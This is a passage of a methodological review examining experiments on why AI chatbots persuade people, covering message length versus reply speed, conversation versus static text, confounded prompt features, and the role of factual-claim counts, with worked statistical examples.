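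The same idea would work for the tailored debunking messages in *Just the Facts*, which answered each believer's stated reasons without a conversation. Researchers could have the model write a message for every participant, then randomly give half of them their own message and half a message written for another believer in the same theory. Both groups' messages would have the same length, tone and number of claims on average because they would come from the same pool. The researchers would have to remove phrases such as "you mentioned" from every message, or people would notice the swap. A third group could read one generic message about the theory. If belief changes varied as much as they did in *Just the Facts*, the experiment would need about 770 people per group to detect a loss of 3 points, a bit under a third of the tailored messages' effect in that study.

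If people changed their views much less after reading a message written for someone else, the relevance of the facts would explain much of the effect, even though giving a chatbot extra data adds so little. If they changed their views just as much, relevance could not explain why the AI's corrections work better than the standard ones in older research, and the number of facts would become a more likely explanation.

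## Is it the conversation that persuades, or the amount and speed of text?

A chatbot can answer objections, which a leaflet can't, but it also gives people much more to read than most leaflets do. When a conversation persuades people more than a static message (a fixed text that they can't reply to), the reason may be the exchange or the extra text.

### Conversations against single texts

In the *Levers* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation. The conversation moved opinion by 2.94 pp (41%) more than the message with GPT-4o, and by 3.60 pp (52%) more with GPT-4.5. Each message therefore moved opinion by about 7 pp, which is roughly two-thirds of the conversation's effect, even though the message takes a minute to read and the conversation lasted nine minutes.

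Argyle and colleagues found no such advantage for conversation. In two experiments in May 2024, with 3,681 Americans in total, GPT-4 argued against people's views on immigration or on controversial topics in schools. Some people read a single message and others had a six-turn conversation. Most of the treatments moved opinion by 2.5 to 4 points, and the conversations did no better than a generic message. The fairest test of interaction is between the message based on the person's background and the conversation in which the model argued directly, because the model had the same background data in both. Their effects didn't clearly differ either.

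The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Argyle and colleagues estimate that they could reliably detect differences between arms of more than about 1.5 points, so they would probably have noticed if conversation had added 3 points, as it did in *Levers*. But if conversation had increased a message's effect of about 3 points by the same proportion as in *Levers*, 41% to 52%, the gain would have been 1.2 to 1.6 points, which is at the limit of what they could detect. Their treatments also lasted no more than a few minutes, and six brief turns may contain little more argument than one well-planned message.

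In one of their conversational arms, the model used motivational interviewing, a counselling technique, and was instructed not to introduce new arguments. This arm often had the weakest effect of the four, and its effect on immigration was not significant. Six turns of attention and follow-up questions, with little argument, did not reliably persuade people.

A persuasive conversation usually contains more words and more factual claims than a static message, takes longer, and answers the person's own objections. The effects of these differences are hard to separate. Suppose the nurse from the earlier example reads a 200-word leaflet about air quality and ambulance times and isn't convinced. In a conversation, the model might mention the night buses in its third reply because she asked about them, or because it had already worked through most of the other arguments for the plan, in which case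 a longer leaflet might have mentioned them too.

### Giving readers as much text

A trial on vaccination against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes several cancers, comes closer to an equal comparison. In *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1,297 parents of children with no known HPV vaccination to one of four groups. One group got no message, and another read government health materials for at least three minutes. The other two talked with GPT-4o for at least three minutes. For one, GPT-4o used its default style, and for the other, a conversational style with at most three sentences per message. The chatbots knew each parent's main reason for not vaccinating. The table shows the immediate effects on parents' intention to vaccinate, relative to no message.

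| Arm | Words the parent received | Effect in standard deviations (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Government materials | 589 to 680 | 0.53 (0.36 to 0.70) |
| Default chatbot | 821 on average | 0.48 (0.30 to 0.65) |
| Conversational chatbot | 373 on average | 0.33 (0.17 to 0.49) |

Neither chatbot did better than a static document of similar length. After 45 days, only the document still had a detectable effect (0.17). Sehgal and colleagues contrast this with an earlier trial in which a chatbot did better than a government brochure, but parents spent much longer with the chatbot.

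Answering objections may still help. With arms of this size, the difference between the materials and the default chatbot has a margin of error of about 0.17, so the chatbot could have been slightly better. Public health agencies also produced the materials, and a generic text by GPT-4o might have done worse. More parents dropped out of the chatbot arms. Of those who began the second survey, 39 in the default arm and 33 in the conversational arm never gave a final rating, compared with 9 in the materials arm. The researchers estimated the missing ratings statistically, which works only if the parents who left resembled those who stayed in the ways that matter.

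In *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, Havin and Kleinman (2025) assigned 200 Hebrew speakers to a human or a GPT-4 bot, and to either a live discussion on Telegram or paragraphs written in advance. A second model condensed each of the bot's live messages and matched it to the participant's style, so the bot's conversations contained less text than usual. People changed 19.2% of their yes-or-no answers after talking with the bot and 18.4% after reading its paragraphs. With 50 people answering five questions in each arm, the difference has a margin of error of at least 7 points, so this is weak evidence that the formats are equally persuasive. The study also had no untreated group to show how many answers people would have changed anyway.

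*Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (Alavi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave 43 people the same five facts about recycling or public transport through an essay, a chatbot or a text-based adventure game. In the chatbot group, 79% said the topic had become more important to them, compared with 29% of the essay group and 14% of the game group. The groups did not differ significantly in whether they reported believing more strongly that recycling or public transport works, or intending to do more of it. The game produced 1,892 words per session and the chatbot 534, so more words around the same facts didn't make people report more change. But each group had only 14 or 15 people, the game's fictional story put some players off, and people's reports of how much they have changed can be wrong.

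*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes an experiment that began within days of the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Its 789 participants held conspiratorial views about the attack. Some had a five-turn conversation with a model that tried to weaken those views, while the control participants either chatted about something irrelevant or read a static fact sheet about the attack. The debunking conversation lowered belief by 0.38 standard deviations relative to the two control groups combined. Because only one of those groups received the facts, this figure doesn't isolate what the conversation added to them. Two months later, after a second assassination attempt, people who had the debunking conversation were half as likely to believe conspiracy theories about the new attack. Facts about the first attack seem unlikely to have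 caused that by themselves, and the linguistic analysis suggests the model also encouraged critical thinking and caution about what is known.

*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* measured how persuasive models were relative to humans, and found no significant difference between seven comparisons that used single messages and five that used interactive conversations. But if conversation helps models and humans equally, this method would show no difference, however large the benefit.

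### Holding an AI to a debater's pace

The throughput experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* keeps the conversation and changes the amount and speed of text. In the first study, elite debaters averaged 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds to write each one, while the AI wrote over five times as much almost instantly. The chat interface may have slowed the debaters somewhat, because they couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. In the second study, Hackenburg and colleagues tried to close the gap in persuasion by coaching the debaters and restricting the AI.

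Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could chat with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations. Afterwards their messages were 19% longer, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 pp (−0.5 to 2.5), which could be chance. The AI's lead over them shrank from 6.0 to 4.1 pp, but about half of that came from the AI doing slightly less well in the second study.

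To slow the AI down, the researchers delayed each message by a random time drawn from a distribution centred on 92 seconds. Shortening its messages was harder, because some models regularly wrote more than the requested length and others wrote less. So the researchers adjusted the length they requested from each model every day, based on how long that model's messages had been so far.

Write Ē for the debaters' average message length, M̄<sub>t</sub> for the model's average up to day *t*, and p<sub>t</sub> for the share of the planned sample already collected. If the remaining messages have an average length of ℓ<sub>t</sub>, the final average will be a weighted average of the old and new messages. The researchers wanted this to equal the debaters' average:

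$$p_t\,\bar{M}_t + (1-p_t)\,\ell_t = \bar{E}$$

Solving for ℓ<sub>t</sub> gives the length to request that day:

$$\ell_t = \frac{\bar{E} - p_t\,\bar{M}_t}{1-p_t}$$

Suppose the target is 51 words, and the model has averaged 60 with 40% of the sample collected. The new request is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words. If the model overshoots again, the next request will be lower still. The corrections can become extreme late in the experiment. A model that has averaged 56 words with 90% of the sample collected would need to average 6 words for the rest. In the experiment itself, the target was 51 words and the final average was 55, close to the debaters' 54.

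This procedure matches only the average message length. A debater might answer one question in ten words and the next in a hundred, while a model with a fixed target may write about the same amount every time. Under this procedure, people who took part on different days may also have received messages of different lengths.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Turns | Effect relative to unrestricted AI, pp (95% interval) |
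|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.7 | −4.1 (−5.7 to −2.5) |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | 6.4 | −4.2 (−5.5 to −2.8) |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | 6.5 | – |

The restricted AI and the coached debaters tied, with a difference of 0.0 pp (−1.7 to 1.6). Both moved opinion by nearly 10 points, so this interval is narrow enough to rule out a large difference between them. But they may have persuaded people in different ways. The AI's conversations lasted longer and contained more factual claims, so the debaters must have made up for this in some other way.

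The restriction cut the AI's text by 82%, from about 1,900 words per conversation to 350, based on multiplying words per turn by the number of turns. It reduced the persuasive effect by about 30%. In *Levers*, replacing the conversation with a 200-word message reduced the effect by a similar share. The two experiments used different models and issues, but both suggest that the first few hundred words produce most of the effect. It is also possible that conversations beat short messages mainly because they contain more text.

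With the restriction, people rated their partner's arguments about 11.8 points weaker out of 100, and their sense of having learned a lot fell by as much. Enjoyment fell by 6.4 points and feeling understood fell by about the same, while ratings of how human the partner seemed rose by 7.5. Hackenburg and colleagues take this as a sign that the restriction acted mainly on information, not on warmth or rapport. That seems the most natural reading, but people who have changed their minds less will probably rate the arguments as weaker whatever the reason, so the ratings are partly another measure of persuasion.

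### Length or delay?

The researchers conclude that the rate at which the AI produces text is probably the source of its advantage. Their experiment supports this in the sense that restricting the rate removed the advantage. But a rate combines an amount with a speed, and they changed both together. A full factorial design would have four arms, of which this experiment had two:

| | Reply in under 1 second | Reply after about 92 seconds |
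|---|---|---|
| About 294 words | Unrestricted AI | Not tested |
| About 55 words | Not tested | Restricted AI, 4.2 pp less persuasive |

If only length matters, long messages should persuade just as well after a delay, and short ones should lose about 4 points even when they arrive immediately. If only delay matters, short messages should persuade as well as long ones, and messages of either length should persuade less when delayed. The two could also interact, since people might accept a wait for a long, detailed answer but resent waiting a minute and a half for three sentences.

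There are good reasons to expect length to matter more than speed. At a typical reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a 294-word message takes well over a minute to read. Someone talking with the unrestricted AI spends about as long reading each reply as someone talking with the restricted AI spends waiting for one. The main advantage of instant replies may be that people spend that time reading arguments instead of waiting.

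If length and delay each account for half of the loss, or 2.1 points, and ratings have a standard deviation of 15, the experiment would need about 1,600 people to detect both main effects with 80% power. Detecting an interaction of 2.1 points would take about 6,400. The researchers would have to choose whether to give every arm the same number of turns or the same number of minutes. People who get short messages read much less in total if the number of turns is equal, but if the time is equal, a model that sends short messages quickly can make up the difference by sending more of them.

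No published experiment seems to have included all four arms, but two have shortened an AI's messages without delaying them. In *Just the Facts*, instructing the AI to be concise halved its output with no sign that it became less persuasive. In the HPV trial, the conversational chatbot wrote 55% less than the default one and its effect was 31% smaller. It wrote 373 words in total, close to the restricted AI's 350, and the proportional loss was almost the same as in the debater experiment, even though there was no added delay. This would fit an explanation based on length alone, but the difference between the two HPV chatbots, 0.15 standard deviations, has a margin of error of about 0.17, and the shorter messages also had a different tone. The missing arm is the one in the table's top right corner, where the AI's messages are delayed but not limited in length.

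### What the person does in the meantime

The restricted AI's delays add up to nearly ten minutes over 6.4 turns, which may not only bore people but also give sceptics time to think of objections. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that the unrestricted AI's long, fast messages leave people less opportunity to argue back.

The study compares how long the effects last, because research on persuasion suggests that opinions people change without much thought tend to fade faster. Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI kept 14% of its effect and the humans kept 5%, the opposite of what we would expect if the AI had simply overwhelmed people. But the interval for the humans' remaining effect runs from −1.1 to 1.9 points, so they could have kept as much as a quarter of it.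 The comparison therefore gives little support to the idea that people were overwhelmed, but it can't rule it out.

People may also argue less for reasons unrelated to speed. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a language model that argued against their initial view. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was another participant. Those who thought their partner was an AI argued less and were persuaded more. In pilot studies, people had rated AI as harder to persuade than humans, often because they thought that it had no real opinions or that its position was fixed. Participants may therefore have seen little point in arguing with it.

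Because the researchers randomised the label, it must have caused both differences. It is harder to establish whether people were persuaded because they argued less, since someone who is already changing their mind has less to argue about. An experimenter could test this by keeping the label the same and asking a random subset of people to write down an objection before each reply.

Tomaino's result suggests another explanation for the restricted AI's loss. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell people whether their partner was a human or an AI, and the restriction made the AI seem more human. If people argue harder with a human, some of the 4.2 points could come from that rather than from the missing text. Telling everyone in both arms that they are talking to an AI would be an easy way to check.

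The effect of the label probably depends on the topic and on who the supposed human is. In the experiment on COVID-19 conspiracy theories described earlier, people changed their beliefs *more* when they thought they were talking to a human, such as a journalist. A journalist may have more authority on a disputed public event than a fellow participant has on the best time to exercise.

A reply can also seem conversational without much back-and-forth. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar with 477 people, who believed they were testing an AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared list and got a wrong answer in a more or less conversational style. One answer was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People found the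 information more credible when the style was more conversational.

Each person sent only one prompt, so the style must have had this effect without any back-and-forth. But Liao and Sundar measured credibility, and results from the HPV trial suggest the effect may not extend fully to persuasion. Parents in that trial rated the conversational chatbot's messages as less effective than the government materials, and its immediate effect on their intentions was the smallest of the three.

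## What has been shown when one instruction changes many features at once?

The conversational instruction in the HPV trial changed both the chatbot's tone and the length of its messages. Many instructions have side effects like this. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) notes that asking a model for different persuasive styles produces texts of very different lengths, and that limiting their length can make them less persuasive.

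An experiment that randomises an instruction given to an AI shows how that instruction affects people's opinions. To attribute the effect to one feature of the AI's messages, such as warmth, we also have to assume that the instruction didn't change any other feature that affects opinions.

### An empathy prompt that seems to do nothing

Suppose a model makes 18 factual claims per conversation, and people rate its warmth at 50 out of 100. An empathy prompt raises the rating to 70. But sympathetic sentences take up room, so the number of claims falls by a third, to 12. If each point of warmth adds 0.1 pp of opinion change and each claim adds 0.3 pp (invented numbers), then

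$$\text{Effect of the prompt} = (0.1 \times 20) + (0.3 \times -6) = 2.0 - 1.8 = 0.2 \text{ pp}$$

The prompt's overall effect is only 0.2 points, although warmth by itself adds 2. A developer can rely on the 0.2 to choose between the two prompts, but a psychologist would be wrong to conclude from it that warmth doesn't persuade people. A bigger sample would only make that mistake look more certain. With 10,000 people and a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% interval would run from about −0.4 to 0.8, which excludes the true effect of warmth.

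Fong and Grimmer, in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, show that any experiment on texts can have this problem. They call a feature such as warmth a latent treatment, because an experimenter can change it only by changing the words, which may change other features too. Comparing people who read texts with and without the feature gives its effect if the text's other features are statistically independent of it or don't affect the outcome. Otherwise the comparison can be biased, like an observational study that leaves out an important variable, even though the researchers assigned the texts at random.

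Fong and Grimmer reviewed 51 articles with text-based treatments from two leading political science journals. In 66% of the 29 survey experiments, another feature might have explained the effect. In 97%, each condition had only one text, so the result might also depend on how that text was written.

### What people infer from a message

Even when two texts differ in only one detail, readers may infer other differences from it. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, asked 3,080 Americans about attacking a country that was developing nuclear weapons. Some read that the country was a democracy and others that it wasn't. Respondents were also asked about ten of its background characteristics, such as wealth, religion and alliances, mostly as they had been ten years earlier. In the basic version of the experiment, the two groups' answers differed significantly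 on all ten. People who read "democracy" pictured a richer, more Christian country that was more likely to be a US ally, so their reluctance to attack it might have had little to do with democracy.

Two versions of a survey are information equivalent if they leave people with the same beliefs about the background. If B<sub>i</sub>(1) and B<sub>i</sub>(0) are person *i*'s background beliefs after reading each version, the condition is

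$$B_i(1) = B_i(0) \quad \text{for every person } i$$

A long list of statistics might lead someone to think that the AI is an expert. That impression is part of the effect if we want to know whether adding statistics persuades people by any route, but it is a rival explanation if we want to know whether people are weighing the statistics themselves.

Dafoe and colleagues tried to prevent such inferences by adding details about the country's trade, alliances and military strength. These details narrowed differences in beliefs mainly about those characteristics and closely related ones, and large differences remained on wealth, region and religion. A story in which chance decided the form of government worked better. In one version a gunman killed the president and the army took over, and in the other the president survived and the country stayed a democracy. Similarly, researchers could tell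 participants that a random draw had made their chatbot brief, so that participants wouldn't take short replies as a sign of a weak case.

This works only if people believe the explanation and don't read anything else into it. In another of the experiments, winners and losers of a lottery for subsidised childcare places still had different beliefs about the employer. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that winning may have led people to assume there were many places. Failures of information equivalence don't always overturn a result, though. In every version of the nuclear experiment, people were less willing to attack a democracy.

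### What a manipulation check can show

The petition study by Hackenburg and colleagues includes an unusually broad manipulation check. Seven of its eight strategies each target one psychological mechanism, such as emotion or anticipated regret, and the eighth combines them. After the conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they had experienced each mechanism. The results form a table with a row for each strategy and a column for each mechanism.

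People generally rated a single-target strategy higher on the mechanism it targeted than on any other, so the models had followed their instructions well enough for people to notice. Without this check, the eight strategies' similar effects on signing could have been explained by the models arguing in much the same way whatever their prompt.

But the prompts also changed ratings they didn't target. The combined prompt raised nearly all the ratings, as intended. Its average across the seven was only among the highest, which suggests that at least one prompt with a single target affected people about as broadly. A strategy that raised its own target and several other ratings could have increased signing through any of them.

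The choice of comparison group also limits the check. Hackenburg and colleagues compared each strategy's rating on its own mechanism with the average for the other seven strategies, leaving out the control group. This shows how each prompt differs from the others, but the effects on signing were measured against the control group. If all eight prompts stirred people's emotions more than the control chat about recycling did, the comparison wouldn't show it, even if emotion accounted for much of the signing.

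People also gave these ratings after deciding whether to sign. Signing a petition may make people more likely to say that they felt committed to the cause or would have regretted doing nothing. Asking before the decision would avoid this, but the questions might affect who signs.

A fuller check would also measure features the instruction was not supposed to change, which Dafoe and colleagues call a placebo test. For an empathy prompt, it could cover the number of words and claims, the reading difficulty and how expert the AI seemed. The strategy ratings by Costello and colleagues serve a similar purpose, and all five groups of strategies differed significantly across the four prompts. Besides telling more stories, the model in the No Facts arm made more appeals to harm and empathy, by 0.58 standard deviations. Such ratings can contain errors, and they cover only the features someone thought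 to look for.

### Many wordings of the same idea

One empathy prompt might happen to make the model brief, but using many wordings averages out such accidental effects. In the petition study's first experiment, about 2,100 of the participants each talked with a model given a random prompt from a pool of 200. That is enough people to estimate the pool's average effect, but roughly 11 per prompt is far too few to compare individual prompts.

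The 200 prompts provided a varied comparison for two fixed information prompts, rather than different wordings of one strategy, so the results don't depend on one badly chosen comparison prompt. Each information prompt had only one wording, so its measured effect includes any effect of that particular wording.

Testing more wordings of an instruction also doesn't remove side effects that all the wordings share. If sympathy always takes up room the model would have used for facts, 200 empathy prompts will reduce the number of claims just as reliably as one.

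Comparing wordings is more informative when they change the features in different proportions. In the invented example, suppose another empathy prompt also raises warmth by 20 points but removes only 2 claims instead of 6. Its effect is 2.0 − 0.6 = 1.4 pp. The two prompts differ by 1.2 pp and four claims, so each claim adds 0.3 pp, which means each point of warmth adds 0.1 pp. This assumes that the effects add up and that the prompts don't differ in anything else that matters. Detecting the 1.2 pp difference with 80% power would take about 4,900 people.

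### Randomising the parts of a message

Fong and Grimmer tested whether Americans would be more willing to help protesters in Hong Kong after reading about earlier US commitments to the territory. They assembled each message from separately written parts, combining two or three of seven arguments, which included the commitments, the protesters' bravery and China's threat to US security. The commitment argument alone had 100 versions, and there were 555,660 possible messages in all.

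Mentioning the commitment raised support by 5.2 points out of 100 (standard error 1.7) in the first run, with 1,983 people, and by 2.7 points (standard error 1.2) in the second, with 2,072. In the first run, every message with three arguments included the commitment, so messages that mentioned it were also longer on average. The second run randomised the number of arguments separately from the commitment. Length may have contributed to the larger effect in the first run, although chance could explain the difference.

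Using a variety of texts let Fong and Grimmer address an objection they hadn't planned for. Many of the commitment messages gave dates from around 1990, which might have made the promise seem long-standing, or out of date. Because some commitment messages had no dates and some of the other messages did, they could adjust for the dates. With just one text per condition, they would have had to run a new experiment. After the adjustment, the estimates barely changed, at 4.7 and 2.5 points.

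Researchers could apply a similar method to a chatbot by randomising, for each reply, whether it should include a statistic, a story or an acknowledgement of what the person had said. This is harder than assembling a leaflet because a prewritten story about a bus driver might fit one conversation and disrupt another. If the model adapts the story to the conversation, it may change other features too.

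### Holding length and claims fixed

Another remedy is to hold constant the features that might interfere, as Rahman and colleagues did in their stock experiment, where even the order of the arguments stayed the same. Participants noticed both kinds of personalisation, so the weak result for matching the AI's style to their personality can't be explained by a failure to notice it.

In the empathy example, researchers could require 18 claims from both versions of the model. But the number of claims is tied to the length of the conversation:

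$$\text{Total words} = (\text{claims} \times \text{words per claim}) + \text{other words}$$

Suppose an ordinary conversation has 1,000 words, with 18 claims of 40 words each and 280 other words, and that empathy adds 240 words. If the claims stay as they are, the conversation grows to 1,240 words. If the researchers cap it at 1,000 words, the model has to drop 6 claims, or keep all 18 and cut each to about 27 words. In each case, the empathetic version also differs in length, number of claims or detail. The researchers could hold all three fixed by removing 240 of the other 280 words, but those words also served a purpose, such as linking the arguments.

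In the Concise arm of *Just the Facts*, the instruction to be brief also changed how densely the replies were packed with claims. It cut words more than claims, so the density rose from 2.1 claims per 100 words to 3.0. If people dislike padding, the higher density may have made up for some of the missing evidence. This would help explain why the shorter replies showed no loss of persuasion, though the experiment did not test this.

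Making a text longer also changes something else about it. If two messages each make ten claims, but one has 300 words and the other 600, the extra 300 words must contain other material, such as explanation, repetition or stories. An experiment that compares the two messages measures the effect of that material. There is also a limit to how short a text can be, since no one can properly explain 20 claims in 50 words. Researchers can therefore partly separate length from the number of claims, as long as both versions make sense, but the result depends on what the extra words contain.

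When we hold one feature fixed, we measure the effects of the others only at that level. Warmth might help more in a conversation with 18 claims than in one with 12. If the empathy prompt does better once the number of claims is fixed, some of the improvement comes from restoring the missing claims and some may come from an interaction between claims and warmth. *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments* points out that such experiments can't separate the two. Adding many constraints can also produce strange texts, a problem Dafoe and colleagues warn about in survey scenarios. A chatbot that has to be warm, tell no stories and make exactly three claims per reply may persuade people less because it sounds odd.

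*Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) avoids prompts and instead uses sparse autoencoders, which pick out features in a model's internal activity, to strengthen or weaken a feature directly while the model writes. This can damage the writing, so the paper rates its quality on a scale from repetitive "stutter" to natural prose. Without such a check, a feature might seem unpersuasive only because strengthening it garbled the text.

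### Editing a finished conversation

In a live chat, changing the model's first reply can change everything the person types afterwards. Researchers can avoid this by editing a finished transcript and showing the versions to new readers. In the nurse's conversation about the car-free centre, they could replace the sentence granting that her worry is reasonable with a neutral one of the same length. Half of the readers would see the original and half the edited version. Because the rest of the text would be identical, any difference between the two groups' opinions, beyond chance, must come from that sentence.

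An edit meant to change one feature has to be small, and an AI may not be the best editor. In *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration* (2026), people had an AI rewrite their replies to harmful posts. Before the rewrite, their drafts were about as elaborate as the replies other people wrote without AI. The rewriting made them more elaborate, as measured by analytical thinking, information density, complexity and length. If researchers asked an AI to add empathy to one version of a transcript and left the other untouched, the AI would probably increase several of these measures too.

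One safeguard is to have the AI rewrite both versions but only paraphrase one of them. *Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance* (2026) did this with online discussions. It changed only the last message from another user, and three people checked whether 540 of the revisions followed their instructions, fitted the discussion and kept to the same target. Language models simulated the readers, so the study is a useful example of how to edit a conversation but not evidence about how people respond.

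Editing also misses some of the sentence's effect on the original conversation. If the model hadn't acknowledged the nurse's worry, she might have repeated it or stopped listening, but in the edited transcript she carries on as if it had. Ending the transcript just after the edited message avoids this mismatch, but readers then see only part of the conversation.

The larger problem is that the reader isn't taking part in the conversation. The model's sympathetic remarks and facts respond to someone else's concerns, and readers can skim them without having to put their own doubts into words. Someone who drives to work might find a point about night buses irrelevant, however kindly worded. An edited transcript can therefore show that a sentence makes the conversation more convincing to an onlooker, but the sentence's effect on the person it was written for could be larger or smaller.

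### Replaying one person's conversation to another

An unedited replay instead tests the effect of taking part in a conversation. One person has a live chat and another reads the same chat in full, so both receive the same claims in the same words. This design would help separate the effect of the back-and-forth from that of the amount of text, but none of the persuasion experiments described so far uses it.

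If the live participants change their opinions more, the explanation could be that they typed, waited for replies or got answers to their own objections. Pairing people who gave the same objection beforehand would make the replayed answers more relevant and narrow down the explanations. The match would still be inexact, since two people worried about night transport may ask different questions.

A replay also shows readers how another person reacted, which can itself be persuasive. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) reports that seeing an AI agent accept an argument can make people more likely to accept it themselves. If the nurse ends by typing that she has changed her mind, readers may change theirs too, whatever they think of the facts. Researchers could remove her last message, or randomise whether readers see it. Removing everything she typed would remove the cue completely,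 but the model's replies might then make little sense.

### Adjusting for the rest of the text

Researchers can try to correct for the problem statistically after the texts are written. The simplest method is to measure other features, such as length, and include them in a regression, as Fong and Grimmer did with dates. The researcher has to know what to measure, and shouldn't adjust for anything that is part of the feature being studied. For example, if warmth consists largely of reassuring sentences, adjusting for reassurance removes most of the warmth.

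Imai and Nakamura (2024), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, estimate the effect of one feature of a text while adjusting for other features that nobody has listed. An open language model writes the texts, or repeats existing ones word for word, and the researchers record the numbers in its internal representation of each text. They show each text to a randomly chosen person. A second network condenses the numbers into a summary of whatever else in the text predicts people's responses. The researchers can then compare texts that have similar summaries but differ in the feature of interest.

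Their main example uses biographies of political candidates. Biographies that mention military service also tend to differ in education, family details and length, so a simple comparison would mix the effects of these differences with the effect of military service. After adjusting for the rest of the text, Imai and Nakamura find that military experience significantly affects how voters rate the candidates on average. In simulations where they knew the true effect, their method had less bias than earlier ones.

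The summary must leave out the feature being studied. If it recorded whether a biography mentions military service, no two biographies with the same summary could differ in that respect, and the researchers would have nothing to compare. Statisticians use the term overlap for the condition that texts with the same summary include some with the feature and some without it. Tierney, Katta and colleagues (2025), in *A Design-based Solution for Causal Inference with Text*, examine how overlap fails when a language model's representation captures the feature too well, and *The Confounder Trap* (2026) describes overlap as "uniquely fragile" in text. If the summary predicts almost perfectly which texts have the feature, overlap may be lacking.

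The method also assumes that someone could change the feature without changing the others, which Imai and Nakamura call separability. This is plausible for two biographies that differ only in military service, but much less plausible for two texts of the same length when one makes 20 more claims. No estimator can make up for the lack of such a pair to compare.

Researchers who don't know which feature matters can search for it. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (Wibisono and Wang, 2026) proposes a method for finding the feature with the largest effect among those a writer could actually change. For a university course description, that might be a more direct style, but it wouldn't be the course's subject, which the writer can't change. The largest effect found in a particular dataset is probably partly due to luck, however. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2022)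 therefore recommends splitting the sample, using one part to find the feature and the other to estimate its effect.

All of these estimators face a further difficulty in live conversations, where the text also depends on what the participant types. Two conversations with similar AI replies can involve very different people, and adjusting for what the AI wrote doesn't remove that difference. When researchers assign finished texts at random, everything that could bias the comparison is in the text, so in principle they can measure it. They can do the same with chats by showing finished transcripts to randomly chosen readers, but those readers haven't taken part in the conversation.

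## Does the number of factual claims explain how persuasive an AI is?

The best-known explanation for AI's persuasiveness is the number of fact-checkable claims the model actually makes. In *Levers*, Hackenburg and colleagues call it "a key mechanism driving these persuasion gains". The Decoder's *AI persuades best by overwhelming people with information* went further, claiming that overwhelming people with information "is what makes AI convincing". The researchers call this feature information density, but they count claims over the whole conversation, not per hundred words, so longer conversations tend to score higher.

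### A line through eight prompts

Hackenburg and colleagues compared prompts rather than individual conversations because they had assigned the prompts at random. Sceptical people tend to draw more claims out of a model, so comparing conversations would mix up the effect of the claims with differences between people.

The analysis used four sets of conversations, two from the first study and one from each of the other two. It averaged the number of claims and the final opinion for each of the eight prompts in each set, which gave 32 pairs of averages. It then fitted a regression with a separate baseline for each set, so that only differences between prompts in the same set affected the slope. Each extra claim was associated with 0.30 percentage points more opinion change (0.23 to 0.38).

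Fitting a line to each of the four sets gives slopes of about 0.40, 0.42, 0.38 and 0.26. The shallowest is from the third study, where the prompts averaged between 2 and 22 claims, compared with between 1 and 9 in the earlier sets. An extra claim may persuade less when someone has already heard a dozen. Leaving the information prompt out of all four sets still gives a pooled slope of about 0.34, so the pattern doesn't depend on that prompt.

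The correlation between claims and persuasion is much less certain than the slope. It is 0.77 in the published paper, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.99, and was almost the same in Hackenburg and colleagues' July 2025 preprint (0.76, from 0.05 to 0.99). The interval is wide because this analysis compares typical levels of claims and persuasion across only eight prompts. The regression for the slope treats the 32 averages as separate observations, although they all come from the same eight prompts. If something peculiar to the social-norms prompt makes it less persuasive, that effect is counted four times. The interval for the slope is therefore probably too narrow for predicting the effect of a ninth prompt.

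Even if the slope is entirely causal, the number of claims would explain less than a fifth of the persuasion. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims and moved opinion by 9.4 points. At 0.30 points each, the claims would account for 1.7 of those points. This seems to conflict with the experiments that banned facts, in which the AI lost more than half of its effect. But those bans probably removed more than facts, and the first few claims may persuade much more than later ones.

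### What the 44% is a share of

Hackenburg and colleagues also report, based on a two-stage analysis, that information density explains 44% of the variability in persuasive effects across all their conditions.

In the first stage, a random forest (a method that combines many decision trees) predicted the number of claims from the experiment's settings (study, model, training method, prompt and personalisation). The prediction for each conversation came from a forest fitted to other conversations, so chance features of that conversation couldn't affect it. In the second stage, a regression predicted the person's final opinion from the predicted number of claims, along with the study and the person's first rating.

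The researchers compared the R² of this regression, meaning the share of the variation in final opinions that it accounts for, with two others. The baseline regression left out the predicted claims. The upper-bound regression added predictions from another random forest, which used the same settings to predict opinion change directly. The comparison amounts to

$$\text{Share} = \frac{R^2_{\text{claims}} - R^2_{\text{baseline}}}{R^2_{\text{upper}} - R^2_{\text{baseline}}}$$

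As an invented example, suppose the baseline has an R² of 0.700, because people's first ratings predict most of the variation in their final ones. If the upper bound is 0.710 and the regression with claims reaches 0.7044, the share is 0.0044 / 0.010, or 44%. But claims would account for only 0.44% of the variation in people's final opinions.

So the 44% is a share of the differences between conditions that the experiment's settings can predict, not of the 9.4-point effect, most of which the conditions have in common. It also doesn't explain why one person's opinion moves further than another's.

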